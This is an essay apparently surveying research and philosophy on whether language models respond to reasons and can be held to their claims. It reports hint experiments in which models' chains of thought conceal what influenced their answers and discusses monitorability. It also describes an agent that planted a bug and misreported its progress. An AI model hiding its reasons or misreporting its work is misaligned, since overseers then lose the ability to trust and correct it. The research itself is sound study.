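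An unfaithful explanation doesn't show that a model had no reason. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug because an experienced colleague recommended it, but tells the patient about a clinical trial that she looked up afterwards. Her explanation is false, yet she had a reason, since the colleague knows the drug well. If she had picked the drug because it came first in an alphabetical list, she would have had no reason, and her story about the trial would have been just as false. To tell the two cases apart, we have to know what influenced her choice.

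### Planting a hint

Researchers can know what influenced a model if they supply the influence themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the usual method:

1. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer.
2. She asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. She keeps only the cases in which the model changed its answer to C.
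4. She counts how many of the chains of thought in those cases acknowledge the hint.

If the hint changed 200 answers and the chain of thought acknowledged it in 50 of them, the faithfulness rate is 25%. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six kinds of hint and found rates of 25% for the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, an open model. Young reports that the chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were not just being brief. When training made models exploit such hints more often, they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

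Young repeated the test on 12 open models, using 498 questions and blunter hints. The five kinds of hint that consisted of added text changed 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models were not reliably more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for it. Young suggests that the blunter hints, later changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference.

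The definition matters a great deal, because Young scored the same cases in two ways. One method searched for telltale phrases, and consulted a panel of three models only if it found none. The other asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the argument in the chain of thought depended on the hint:

| Hint | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
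| A professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Models nearly always acknowledged the professor when measured by the first method, but they openly relied on his opinion in only about half the cases when measured by the second. A model might note in its chain of thought what the professor believes and then argue for the answer on other grounds, so that it mentions his opinion without giving it as its reason.

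Most of these hints are reasons of a sort. A professor's opinion is evidence, and an answer key, even a stolen one, is better evidence. A model that follows such a hint without saying so is like the doctor who followed her colleague's advice. Young also used a hint that gave no evidence, moving a wrong answer to the top of the list. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the comparison, so the study provides little evidence about influences that are not reasons.

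In a rougher count based on key words, Young also found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young thinks the models suppress what they have recognised. But the question included an instruction to select exactly one answer, so the models may have left their reasons out of the final answer because nobody had asked for any.

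How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on whether the hint is right. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints to logical puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that receives a correct hint may find a sound argument for the answer and so have less need to mention the hint. *CRoS* (2026) avoids this problem by giving only wrong hints, and only on questions that the model answers correctly without one. Its questions are also open-ended. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that abandoned its answer and picked another at random would choose the hinted one a third of the time, and an experimenter would wrongly attribute the change to the hint.

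### Hints that work through the argument

A detective receives an anonymous tip, searches a garden and finds the murder weapon. In court she cites the weapon and not the tip. The tip explains why she looked in the garden, but the weapon is her reason for believing that the owner is guilty. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can similarly be faithful without mentioning a hint the model was given. The hint might lead the model to an argument, and the argument might then determine its answer.

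If the hinted answer is wrong, the argument for it must go wrong somewhere, and we need to know why the model accepted the faulty step. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several possibilities. The hint might produce reasoning so illogical that the model would reject it at once if it had not seen the hint. It might add a slight bias to many steps, or affect only how the model frames the question or how it weighs the evidence at the end. The paper proposes distinguishing these possibilities by resampling, or having the model continue from different points in the text and comparing the answers it reaches.

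For example, an experimenter could keep the first five sentences that a model wrote after seeing a hint, delete the hint, and have the model finish the text a hundred times. If it still usually reached the hinted answer, those five sentences would be enough to produce it. But the argument could cause the answer and still be a rationalisation of it. If the model would never have written the third sentence without the hint, it may have written that sentence only because it led to the hinted answer.

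### Changing the written steps

Experimenters can also alter the chain of thought. Young describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text. The answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the model must be using the text. An unchanged answer may mean that the text is irrelevant, or that the model detected the mistake and corrected it without writing the correction down. In the second case, the model would have responded to a reason even though its answer did not change.

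A model may also depend on its written steps without depending on what they mean. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of a chain of thought can have surprisingly little bearing on whether the final answer is right. Models have sometimes done better after training on chains of thought that were invalid or even nonsensical. Perhaps the extra text helps partly by giving the network more steps of computation. By contrast, someone writing out a proof uses each line as a premise for later ones, and would stop if she found a false one.

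A chain of thought can be incomplete and still help people supervise a model. Its monitorability is how well a reader can use it to find out what the model is doing and why. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that chains of thought can be informative even when they are not strictly faithful. Young also cites Meek and colleagues, who found that a model can seem faithful but be hard to monitor because it omits key factors. In September 2026, OpenAI found that the chain of thought of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable. Researchers can also look inside the network to find out what produced an answer.

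### Procedures that work on any content

A network could get from "7 divides 91" to "91 is not prime" through a stored link between those two sentences or through a general procedure. Shea contrasts general procedures with content-specific links of this kind. Only a general procedure would work for a number that was not in the training data, so evidence that models use such procedures counts against the claim that they merely repeat associations.

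The clearest evidence comes from small networks trained for one purpose. In a 2025 study that Millière and Buckner describe, Wu and colleagues trained a transformer to track variables in simple programs. If a program sets *a* to 5, then *b* to *a*, then *c* to *b*, the network has to follow the chain back to 5 to give the value of *c*. The researchers intervened on the network's internal activity and found that it used this activity as a kind of memory with addresses. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, fetched what was stored at each address. The same method worked whatever the letters and values were.

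Early in training, the network relied on shallow tricks tied to particular content, and it developed the general method later. Training on examples was therefore enough to produce a general procedure that nobody had built in. But following variables through a program is a narrow skill, and this network never had to judge whether a premise was true or an objection was relevant.

The argument "All mammals live on land; whales are mammals; so whales live on land" is valid, although its first premise and its conclusion are false. Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models trained on ordinary text can form a general circuit for arguments of this kind, meaning a part of the network that handles them whatever they are about. But other parts of the network, which encode knowledge of the world, can override this circuit. A model might therefore accept an argument about imaginary animals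 and reject one of the same form about whales.

Someone who knows that whales live in the sea has a good reason to doubt that all mammals live on land, so she can reasonably reject the argument about whales. She makes a mistake only if the question was whether the conclusion follows. Lampinen and colleagues found that language models show such content effects, which are familiar from studies of people. According to Millière and Buckner, the models in that study were also less confident on problems that took people longer to answer.

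### Errors that people also make

People in one study considered a card game in which at least one of two things is true: Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. They also knew that Sally has a king. About 60% said it follows that Mary has an ace. It doesn't, because the part about John might be the only true one, and Sally could still have a king.

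*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses a theory of human reasoning that explains this mistake. According to the theory, people treat the first premise as a question with two possible answers. Sally's king fits the answer about Mary, so people discard the other answer too early. The researchers used a computer program to generate 383 problems on which the theory predicts people will commit a fallacy. They set the problems in invented situations, such as an alchemist studying cosmic dust, and gave them to 38 models.

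On average, 40.6% of the models' conclusions were logically correct. Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, did no better on these problems, but a larger share of their mistakes matched the theory's predictions. The rank correlation between a model's rating and that share was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. Reversing the order of the premises prevented many of the fallacies, as it often does in people. It turned half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies into correct answers.

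Richardson and colleagues do not claim that models and people share a mechanism, and note that models may have learnt these fallacies from text written by people who committed them. They compared the models with the theory's predictions, not with people's answers to the same problems. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers limited how long the reasoning models could think, so current models may do much better.

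Someone who commits a fallacy can still be responding partly to reasons. For example, someone who concludes that Mary has an ace is responding to Sally's king, which fits one of the possibilities. But the order of two premises is not a reason for anything, so a person or model whose conclusion depends on that order is partly responding to something other than reasons.

### Representations a model can report and reason with

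None of these findings tells us whether what a model can say about its thinking has anything to do with how it thinks. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, investigated this in several of Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer ℓ of a model, they calculated

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

Here h_ℓ is the network's activity in that layer at one position in a text, and h_final is its activity in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in h_ℓ would change h_final. E is the average over many positions in a thousand texts. From this average, the researchers worked out which pattern of activity makes the model more disposed to produce each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later. Averaging matters because a pattern might lead to a word in one text for reasons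 peculiar to that text.

They used the name "J-space" for the set of states made up of a few such patterns. In one test, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the pattern for "soccer" was strongly active. When they replaced this with the pattern for "rugby", the model said "rugby".

The same patterns also carried unspoken steps of reasoning. To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts like this, such a swap produced the corresponding answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find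 the number, rather than that the "spider" pattern already contained some of the pattern for "8".

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether one representation could serve many purposes. They replaced the model's representation of France with that of China in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to the right ones for China. They made 192 swaps across sixteen questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. The model gave the expected answer in 76 cases, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Swaps between countries worked best, and swaps between number words worked poorly, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in some other way.

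Much of what a model does bypasses the J-space. After Sonnet 4.5 had read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French when asked, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently used information about the language in at least two ways, only one of which relied on the representations behind its reports.

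The team then suppressed the most active patterns. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer many multiple-choice questions, but under the strongest suppression it lost nearly all its ability to solve problems with an unspoken intermediate step. Its performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the model used the written steps to do work it would otherwise have done internally. In such cases the chain of thought seems to be part of how the model reaches its answer.

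Another experiment linked the reasons a model would give to its behaviour. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when someone interrupted its work with a question. They then tested it on 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had looked for software bugs, found none, and created one itself. Haiku had to continue as that agent and summarise its progress. The training reduced its average dishonesty from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, although nobody asked it to reflect during the test and it had never practised writing honest summaries. Removing the patterns for 176 words such as "ethical" and "truth" raised its dishonesty to 0.22. Removing the same patterns from the model without this training made no difference.

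Learning to state certain reasons had therefore changed how the model acted even when it stated none. This is some of the best evidence that a model's stated reasons can be connected with what moves it. But the result does not show that the model weighed honesty against other considerations, because an active pattern for "truth" might simply make honest wording more likely.

### Are these concepts available to reasoning in general?

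The paper's title draws a comparison with global workspace theory. According to this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, so that a person can report it, reason with it and act on it. Gurnee and colleagues claim only a functional similarity and take no position on whether the models have experiences.

This kind of availability resembles the inferential promiscuity that Stich required of beliefs. Hurley's monkey lacks it, since she can use a pattern of reasoning about rank but not about fruit. The representation of France was much more widely available, because the model could use it to answer several different questions. Still, nearly half of the 192 swaps failed even at double strength, and most of the questions required only recalling a fact about the thing named.

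A more serious limitation is that the method lists active concepts without showing how the model combines them. The concepts "seven", "ninety-one" and "divides" would appear on the list whether the model was representing that 7 divides 91 or that 91 divides 7. Only the first is a reason to deny that 91 is prime. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that the method directly finds only concepts that a single token in the model's vocabulary can express. So the experiments support the claim that some concepts are widely available to a model, but they provide much less evidence about whether whole thoughts are.

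### People who misreport their reasons

In a 2005 experiment on choice blindness, people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenters secretly handed them the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Those features could not have been their reasons, though presumably something about the face they chose had attracted them.

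Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, cite this as one of many situations in which people confabulate, or invent explanations of their own minds. They think people have real insight into their thinking, but mostly when it is slow and step-by-step. They see a possible parallel in earlier work by the same group at Anthropic, which found that a model's account of how it adds two numbers has little to do with how it gets the sum. Dehaene and colleagues caution that nobody has yet documented such a mismatch well enough in the J-space.

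The people who chose the photographs had reasons for their choices even though they misreported them, so we should not conclude that a model has no reasons because it misreports them. But the comparison doesn't excuse every unfaithful chain of thought. Adding two small numbers and preferring a face are quick and automatic, whereas a chain of thought looks like slow, step-by-step reasoning, which people can often report well. A model that writes a long argument and leaves out the hint that decided its answer is therefore more like a judge who omits a bribe from a written judgment than like someone explaining why he likes a face.

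Models have also learnt from an enormous number of human explanations, so they can produce a good argument for an answer regardless of how they reached it. People can do this too, but usually within a narrower range of subjects. We don't know whether models misreport their reasons more often than people do, because the hint studies described here did not give people the same questions and hints.

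### What mechanisms could settle

On a causal view, a thinker responds to a reason when it changes her mind through a general ability to tell good reasons from bad ones. If this view is right, researchers could test whether the chatbot withdrew its claim about 91 because 7 divides 91. They would have to find the internal state that represents this fact and alter it to represent 7 as not dividing 91, while leaving the user's words and tone unchanged. If the chatbot still withdrew its claim, the divisor was not why it did so, and its explanation was false.

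If the chatbot kept its claim, the divisor made a difference, but possibly in the wrong way. A pupil might notice that 7 divides 91, panic at her mistake, and blurt out "not prime" only because it is the opposite of what she said before. To rule this out, the researchers would need to repeat the test with other numbers and with unsound objections. If the chatbot used the same procedure to accept the sound objections and reject the unsound ones, they would have good evidence that it was responding to reasons in the causal sense.

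Boghossian's taking condition also requires a thinker to take her premises to support her conclusion, and McDowell requires her to be able to step back and ask whether they do. GPT-5 mini often said that a new fact weakened a conclusion and then kept the conclusion. Researchers could change the internal state behind a model's assessment of the fact to find out whether that assessment has any effect on the conclusion. If a model's assessments of reasons never affected its conclusions, it would be hard to describe it as thinking critically about its answers.

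Brandom would say that even a complete account of the mechanism would not settle what the model is committed to. Calling the berry a raspberry committed Ana to its belonging to the village school, but nobody could discover this by examining her brain, because it depends on who owns the raspberries. Similarly, a map of the chatbot's circuits might show everything it would infer from "91 is prime" without showing what that claim would commit it to, or whether it had made a claim at all.

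## Can a language model be held to what it says?

A maths teacher asks a chatbot for the prime numbers between 80 and 100, and it lists 83, 89, 91 and 97. She prints the list on a worksheet, then learns that 91 is not prime. If a colleague had given her the list, she could ask him how he made the mistake, expect him to correct it, and rely on him less in future. She can do something similar with the chatbot. It will give an explanation and apologise, and she can check its lists from now on. Philosophers who draw on Brandom disagree about whether she would be holding the chatbot to a claim or only finding out how well a tool works.

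### Commitments and tools

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, complain that philosophers have neglected this question, and name Heinrichs and Knell (2021) as an important exception. Heinrichs and Knell wrote before chatbots were common. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who claims to know something undertakes a commitment to give reasons for it if asked.
2. To undertake a commitment, a speaker must understand herself as bound by norms in her dealings with others.
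3. Present AI systems do not seem able to understand themselves in this way.
4. So they make no knowledge claims, and people should treat them as very sophisticated tools.

Their examples were online shopping recommendations, a program that plays Go, and a program that classifies photographs of skin. A customer can ask a bookseller why she recommends a novel and argue with her about it afterwards, but can't do either with a list of recommendations. Chatbots do answer follow-up questions and objections, so the argument now depends mostly on step 2.

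That step seems to require more than Brandom does. On his account, a speaker undertakes a commitment by doing something that entitles others to attribute that commitment to her. Parents ask small children how they know things long before the children have any idea of a norm. Brandom also thinks well of the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Heinrichs and Knell object that much conversation is small talk, with no exchange of reasons. But a questioner could ask only for reasons, so their objection supports a stricter test of the same kind.

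Marchettoni replied to accounts like theirs in 2025. His argument is shorter:

1. Any system that can play Brandom's game of exchanging reasons has a place in the space of reasons.
2. The complexity of a neural network does not prevent a system from playing it.
3. So a system built on such a network can have a place there.

This leaves open what counts as playing the game. A chess program plays chess by making legal moves, whether or not it understands itself as a player. But a program that fills in and signs a lease does not become liable for the rent. If making a claim is like making a chess move, chatbots already do it. But if it means taking on an obligation, as signing a lease does, Heinrichs and Knell can accept Marchettoni's first premise and still say that chatbots only appear to play. Brandom's comparison of a commitment to a strike in baseball favours the first view, while his talk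 of responsibility favours the second.

Marchettoni also thinks his conclusion reopens the debate about whether algorithms need to be transparent. People answer for their claims by giving reasons, without anyone having to examine their brains. A system in the space of reasons might do the same, which would make it less important for engineers to explain its circuits. But this would help only if the reasons it gave were the ones that led to its answers, and the experiments with planted hints show that they often are not.

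### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady start from a worry about machines that cause harm. If a machine cannot be responsible for the harm, and no person had enough control over the machine to be fairly blamed, then there is a "responsibility gap". They argue that a similar gap affects what machines tell us:

1. Asserting something is an action, and the speaker takes responsibility for justifying what she asserts.
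2. Machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So a machine's output gives people a reason to believe something only if a person vouches for it.

Sparrow and Flenady say people rarely notice the gap because someone has usually vouched for a machine before they use it. A driver who relies on a fuel gauge, for example, is relying on its manufacturer. Sparrow and Flenady also think some familiar worries about machines' actions are really about testimony. In their view, software that only lists targets, which people then routinely attack, is no less troubling than software that fires the weapon.

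The last step is less alarming than it first sounds, because a user who has tested a chatbot for herself can vouch for what it says. Brandom himself allows that someone who knows a parrot to be reliable can infer from its squawk that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady accept this but hold the person who draws the inference responsible for it. The user still cannot pass a challenge on to the chatbot. When Ana repeated what the gardener had told her, she could send a doubter to the gardener. A teacher who tells an angry father that the chatbot said so has given an excuse for her worksheet but not a justification.

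The gap matters most for claims that people have to take on trust. A user who reads that 7 times 13 is 91 can do the multiplication, but a patient whose doctor repeats a program's diagnosis needs someone to vouch for it if neither of them can check it.

### Moral responsibility, remorse and bodies

Sparrow and Flenady say that nearly everyone who has considered the matter accepts their second premise, but they also defend it with an argument that draws on Wittgenstein. To hold someone responsible, people must be able to conceive of her feeling remorse, of punishing her, and of feeling remorse themselves if they blamed her unjustly. These ideas make sense only where people can tell remorse from, say, irritation at being caught, which they do by looking at a face and listening to a voice. Nobody knows what it would be for something that looks like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. Sparrow and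 Flenady concede that this argument is controversial, but they point out that their main argument works with any other reason for denying that machines are full moral agents.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the first two premises to the third, because the first is about responsibility for justifying a claim and the second is about moral responsibility. A six-year-old who says that the cat is in the garden is not yet a full moral agent, but her mother can ask how she knows, and can expect her to take it back when the cat comes down the stairs. Similarly, if a man who has never felt remorse says that the last train left at nine, people can ask him how he knows, and can stop believing him if he turns out to have made it up. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that remorse is at least conceivable in his case, but it is hard to see how that affects whether he can be asked to justify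 his claim about the train.

They can reply that people already judge each other's claims in partly moral terms. Someone may feel ashamed of missing an obvious detail, colleagues may leave her out of later discussions, and a professional body may punish her for malpractice. Moral terms do fit an accountant who signs a set of accounts without reading them, since she wrongs the people who rely on her. But leaving someone out of a discussion only requires others to stop relying on what she says. Brandom allows for sanctions like this, which change a person's standing and need not hurt. So the two kinds of responsibility often go together in adults, but this does not show that a speaker needs both.

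A body does not seem necessary either, since companies have none and still publish statements, correct them and pay fines for false ones. Sparrow and Flenady could say that the people who run the company are really speaking. That is a good answer when somebody approved the statement, but nobody approved the chatbot's remark about 91.

Another of their points is stronger. Brandom describes a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but has no thought of picking up his favourite toy and leaving. He does not know what he is saying, because he does not know what it commits him to doing. Sparrow and Flenady note that ChatGPT could sometimes report that a red thing is not green, but could not stop at a red light. The objection is that ChatGPT lacks an ability that a speaker must have, so engineers can try to supply it. Developers now connect language models to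 other software and let them act. If such a system reports that a program has a serious security flaw and then installs the program anyway, it is in the same position as the two-year-old. If it holds off and explains why, it has met at least part of the objection.

### Intentions and interests

Other philosophers doubt that chatbots speak at all. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, cite Gubelmann (2024) among those who think chatbots lack the intentions that speech requires. Gubelmann argues that speaking is an action, that an action must serve some goal of the agent's own, and that a language model is an artefact with no goals of its own. He compares a chatbot's good advice to a message that a tortoise traces in the sand by coincidence. Even if the message saves someone's life, the tortoise has not told her anything.

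The comparison leaves out that the chatbot's advice tends to be good because developers trained it to be helpful, whereas the tortoise's message helps by luck. As Williams and Bayne point out, this kind of training may give a chatbot's outputs the function of informing people. A false answer would then be a failure even if the chatbot had no intention to inform, whereas a false message from the tortoise would not be a failure in this sense.

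Gubelmann also suggests that "artificial speaker" may be a contradiction in terms, because a machine that came to set its own goals would no longer be a mere artefact in the sense he takes from Kant. He allows that language models might be a first step towards such a machine. But on this view, calling language models mere artefacts assumes that they have no goals of their own. This assumption needs separate evidence, especially for systems that break a large task into smaller goals and change their plans when something fails.

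*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations, that understanding other minds requires a causal theory of them, and that performing a speech act requires understanding other minds. Experiments could refute the first claim, and the third may exclude too many speakers. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton describes a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie. The child makes herself understood, although she is too young to intend her mother to recognise her intention.

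Brandom distinguishes sapience, the ability to make claims and answer for them, from sentience, the ability to feel. A parrot is sentient but not sapient, because it makes no claims. Ryan Simonelli has argued on inferentialist grounds that a system might also be sapient without being sentient. If so, a language model could understand what it says even if it feels nothing.

An obstacle to holding a language model to what it says is Butlin and Viebahn's requirement that others be able to sanction a speaker. As Williams and Bayne explain, Butlin and Viebahn set three conditions for this. People must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn support the third condition with an imaginary thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates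 itself. It meets the first two conditions, yet nobody would say that it asserts anything. They conclude that a speaker needs interests, and that something probably has interests only if it is conscious or cares about itself or its surroundings.

But the thermometer lacks more than interests. It cannot explain why it is 21 degrees, object when someone says it is 30, or withdraw conclusions drawn from a wrong reading. A chatbot can appear to do all of these. To show that interests are what matters, Butlin and Viebahn would need an example of something that can do everything else a speaker does but still asserts nothing. A chatbot may be the closest example, which is why people who disagree about chatbots tend to disagree about the third condition too.

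### The edge of assertion

Williams and Bayne think the case that chatbots make assertions is too good to dismiss. They note that people already treat a chatbot's fiction and its factual answers differently. A false sentence about Napoleon is not a mistake in a short story that a user has asked for, but if she asked for a history of France, people say that the chatbot has hallucinated. This complaint makes sense only if the chatbot was presenting the sentence as a fact. Chatbots also defend and explain what they have said, mostly avoid contradicting it, and take it back when someone shows that it is unsupported, as people expect of anyone who makes an assertion.

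Williams and Bayne take the objections about understanding, intention and norms just as seriously, so they look for a middle position. Children do not go straight from babbling to assertion, and Williams and Bayne call what comes in between "proto-assertion". A toddler points at a cat and says "dog". Her father tells her it's a cat, and she says "cat". He has corrected something she said, though he would not accuse her of making an unjustified claim. Williams and Bayne think that at least some chatbots make proto-assertions.

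Sambrotta prefers to call a chatbot's utterances "degenerate speech acts", which simulate assertion. Both proposals explain why the teacher might feel that the chatbot told her something and also feel silly for blaming it. They differ over whether chatbots have made a start on asserting things. Fathers treat toddlers as speakers partly because this helps them become speakers, and each correction brings the toddler a little closer to being one. It is much less clear what the teacher helps to develop when she corrects the chatbot.

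### Who would hold the commitment?

If the chatbot's claim about 91 was a commitment, something must have made that commitment. The most obvious candidate is the trained network, but Chalmers's objection to that candidate applies here too, since the network produces different answers for different users. It would be committed to incompatible claims on a great many subjects and entitled to very few of them. It also could not withdraw a claim during a conversation, because its weights stay the same.

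Chalmers's preferred candidate, which lasts through a single conversation, does better because it said that 91 was prime and can defend the claim or take it back. But it no longer exists when the conversation ends. If the teacher trusts the chatbot less the next day, she is penalising a different speaker, which has never told her anything false.

People usually place their trust in something that lasts longer, the assistant character that a company gives a name and a manner. Users say that ChatGPT is good at recipes or that Claude once misled them. This character has a reputation to lose, but it also tells different people incompatible things and has no way of finding out that it has done so. Its developers may change its views in the next version for reasons that nobody presented to it.

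The company that runs a chatbot can remember complaints, pay compensation and retrain the model. If a bank's chatbot tells a customer that a transfer is free, it seems fair to hold the bank to that, because the bank invited her to rely on the answer. The philosopher Philip Nickel compared talking machines to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but her father makes the request. Williams and Bayne object that the father knows what he wants her to say, whereas there is no such person behind a typical chatbot. When the chatbot told a teacher that 91 was prime, no one at the company believed that or knew that the teacher had asked.

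Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also denies that treating chatbots as proxies can close the responsibility gap. He thinks responsibility for what a chatbot says seems to belong best to the chatbot itself. That leaves a choice between denying that chatbots speak and broadening the idea of responsibility to cover them.

There may be no single answer. When a colleague says something mistaken, the same person defends or withdraws the claim, loses some reputation and pays for any damage. With a chatbot, the claim is defended or withdrawn in the conversation, the character loses the reputation, and the company pays for the damage, if anyone does. Philosophers who disagree about whether the chatbot undertook a commitment may be thinking of different parts of this arrangement.

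### What "I was wrong" does

When a person says "I was wrong, 91 isn't prime", she withdraws her earlier commitment and tells others to stop relying on it. She also restricts what she can say later. If she lists 91 as a prime next week, anyone who heard her can remind her of the correction and expect an explanation.

When a chatbot withdraws its claim that 91 is prime, the user can largely hold it to that withdrawal for the rest of the conversation, because the withdrawal stays in the text from which the model computes each reply and she can point to it. In a new conversation, the chatbot may call 91 prime again. Leighton concludes from such cases that no genuine revision took place. He calls language models "norm-sensitive", because they adjust when someone shows them a mistake, but not "norm-responsible", because they do not recognise their claims as their own and as binding on them. Monti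 (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, similarly argues that chatbots adapt to what users write without the self-reflection that Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication requires.

But a withdrawal can be genuine even if the speaker later forgets it. A man who can no longer form lasting memories might look at the calendar his wife shows him at breakfast and agree that his appointment is on Tuesday, not Monday. By lunchtime he might be saying Monday again, but he did change his mind at breakfast, and for a good reason. His wife can ask him to write down the correction, and when he later sees the note in his own handwriting, he will probably want to sort out the contradiction.

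Leighton thinks a model would feel no such pressure. It may reason its way to one answer to a moral dilemma and, after a reset, to the opposite answer, without recognising any tension. But after a reset the model has no access to its first answer, so it could not recognise a tension even if it were perfectly responsible. A fair test would show the model both answers and tell it that it had given them. Telling a model that an answer is its own may affect how it responds. Gemma gave extra weight to its earlier answer about a city's latitude, but not when the experimenters said that the answer came from another model. Gemma was therefore somewhat sensitive to whether an answer was its own, even if this looks more like stubbornness than a sense of responsibility.

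Saved notes can carry a model's withdrawal of a claim into a new conversation. Leighton says that retrieving an old statement is not the same as owning it, because the model may repeat or reject it depending on what the new context makes likely. The distinction is fair, but keeping a commitment in writing does not make it any less one's own. People rely on diaries for this, as committees do on minutes. Whether the system owns a commitment depends on what it does when the record conflicts with what it is about to say.

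Researchers could test this with questions that a model often gets wrong. They would save a note that the model had given a certain answer and withdrawn it after a sound objection, then ask something that depended on the answer. In a second version, they would attribute the mistake to a different model. If the two notes had the same effect, the model would be using its record only as information. If only the first note also led it to correct its other work that relied on the mistake, it would be doing something closer to keeping a commitment. This would still be evidence about a capacity, so Heinrichs and Knell could ask whether the model understood itself as bound.

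The question becomes more practical with agent systems, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Suppose an agent reports on Monday that a piece of software has passed its tests, and three people build on it. On Wednesday the agent discovers that it ran the wrong tests. It would have to tell those people, not just record the error in its own log, because they are still relying on the report. It would also have to find out which parts of its own later work to redo. The company might then require someone to check the agent's results before it publishes them. Unlike a low rating in training, this sanction takes away a permission, and the agent could be told why it lost that permission.

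*Asymmetric Communication* would not accept that the agent had thereby acquired commitments, because it holds that having a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction the speaker, and the speaker bears the consequences. No behaviour, however sophisticated, could establish this. The paper leaves open whether future institutions might give artificial systems such a position. A company that gives an agent permissions and takes them away for bad reports has built a small part of such an institution. But the agent may not bear the loss in any sense that matters to it, which brings the argument back to Butlin and Viebahn's third condition.

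### A test with three prompts

Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried to apply Brandom's standard to an actual conversation. He put three prompts to Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, in November 2025, and a student journal published the result in May 2026. He treated the model as a single speaker throughout and kept score of its claims:

| Prompt | The model's reply | Muhammad's assessment |
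|---|---|---|
| Should governments ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends? | Adults should be free to choose, and AI companions can give "genuine comfort"; the risks call for regulation, not a ban | A clear set of commitments that support one another |
| Reconsider, using terms such as "manipulative targeting" | The concerns are serious and strengthen the case for regulation, as with social media | The model accepts the new terms but does not revise what it said about free choice |
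| Long-term studies show that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health | This is in tension with the earlier answer, and bans would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread | The model describes a revision but does not clearly make one |

Muhammad was looking for the model to withdraw its claim in the first person, such as by saying that its earlier claim about comfort was false. The model instead wrote about what would follow "if the data showed" serious harm. He concludes that the model was better at describing how a rational speaker would revise her commitments than at revising its own.

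The method is useful because it examines what happens to a whole set of claims, not just whether an answer changes. The third prompt is not a clean test, however, because the model did not have to withdraw its claim. AI companions could give genuine comfort and still do harm in the long run, just as whisky may comfort a lonely man every evening and make him lonelier over the years. The model also had only the user's word that the studies existed, which is a reason to answer conditionally. The second prompt used stronger words but gave no new evidence, so the model would have looked sycophantic if it had given up its conclusion. Muhammad is right, though, that if companies manipulate lonely people, this bears on how freely those people choose, and the model did not address it.

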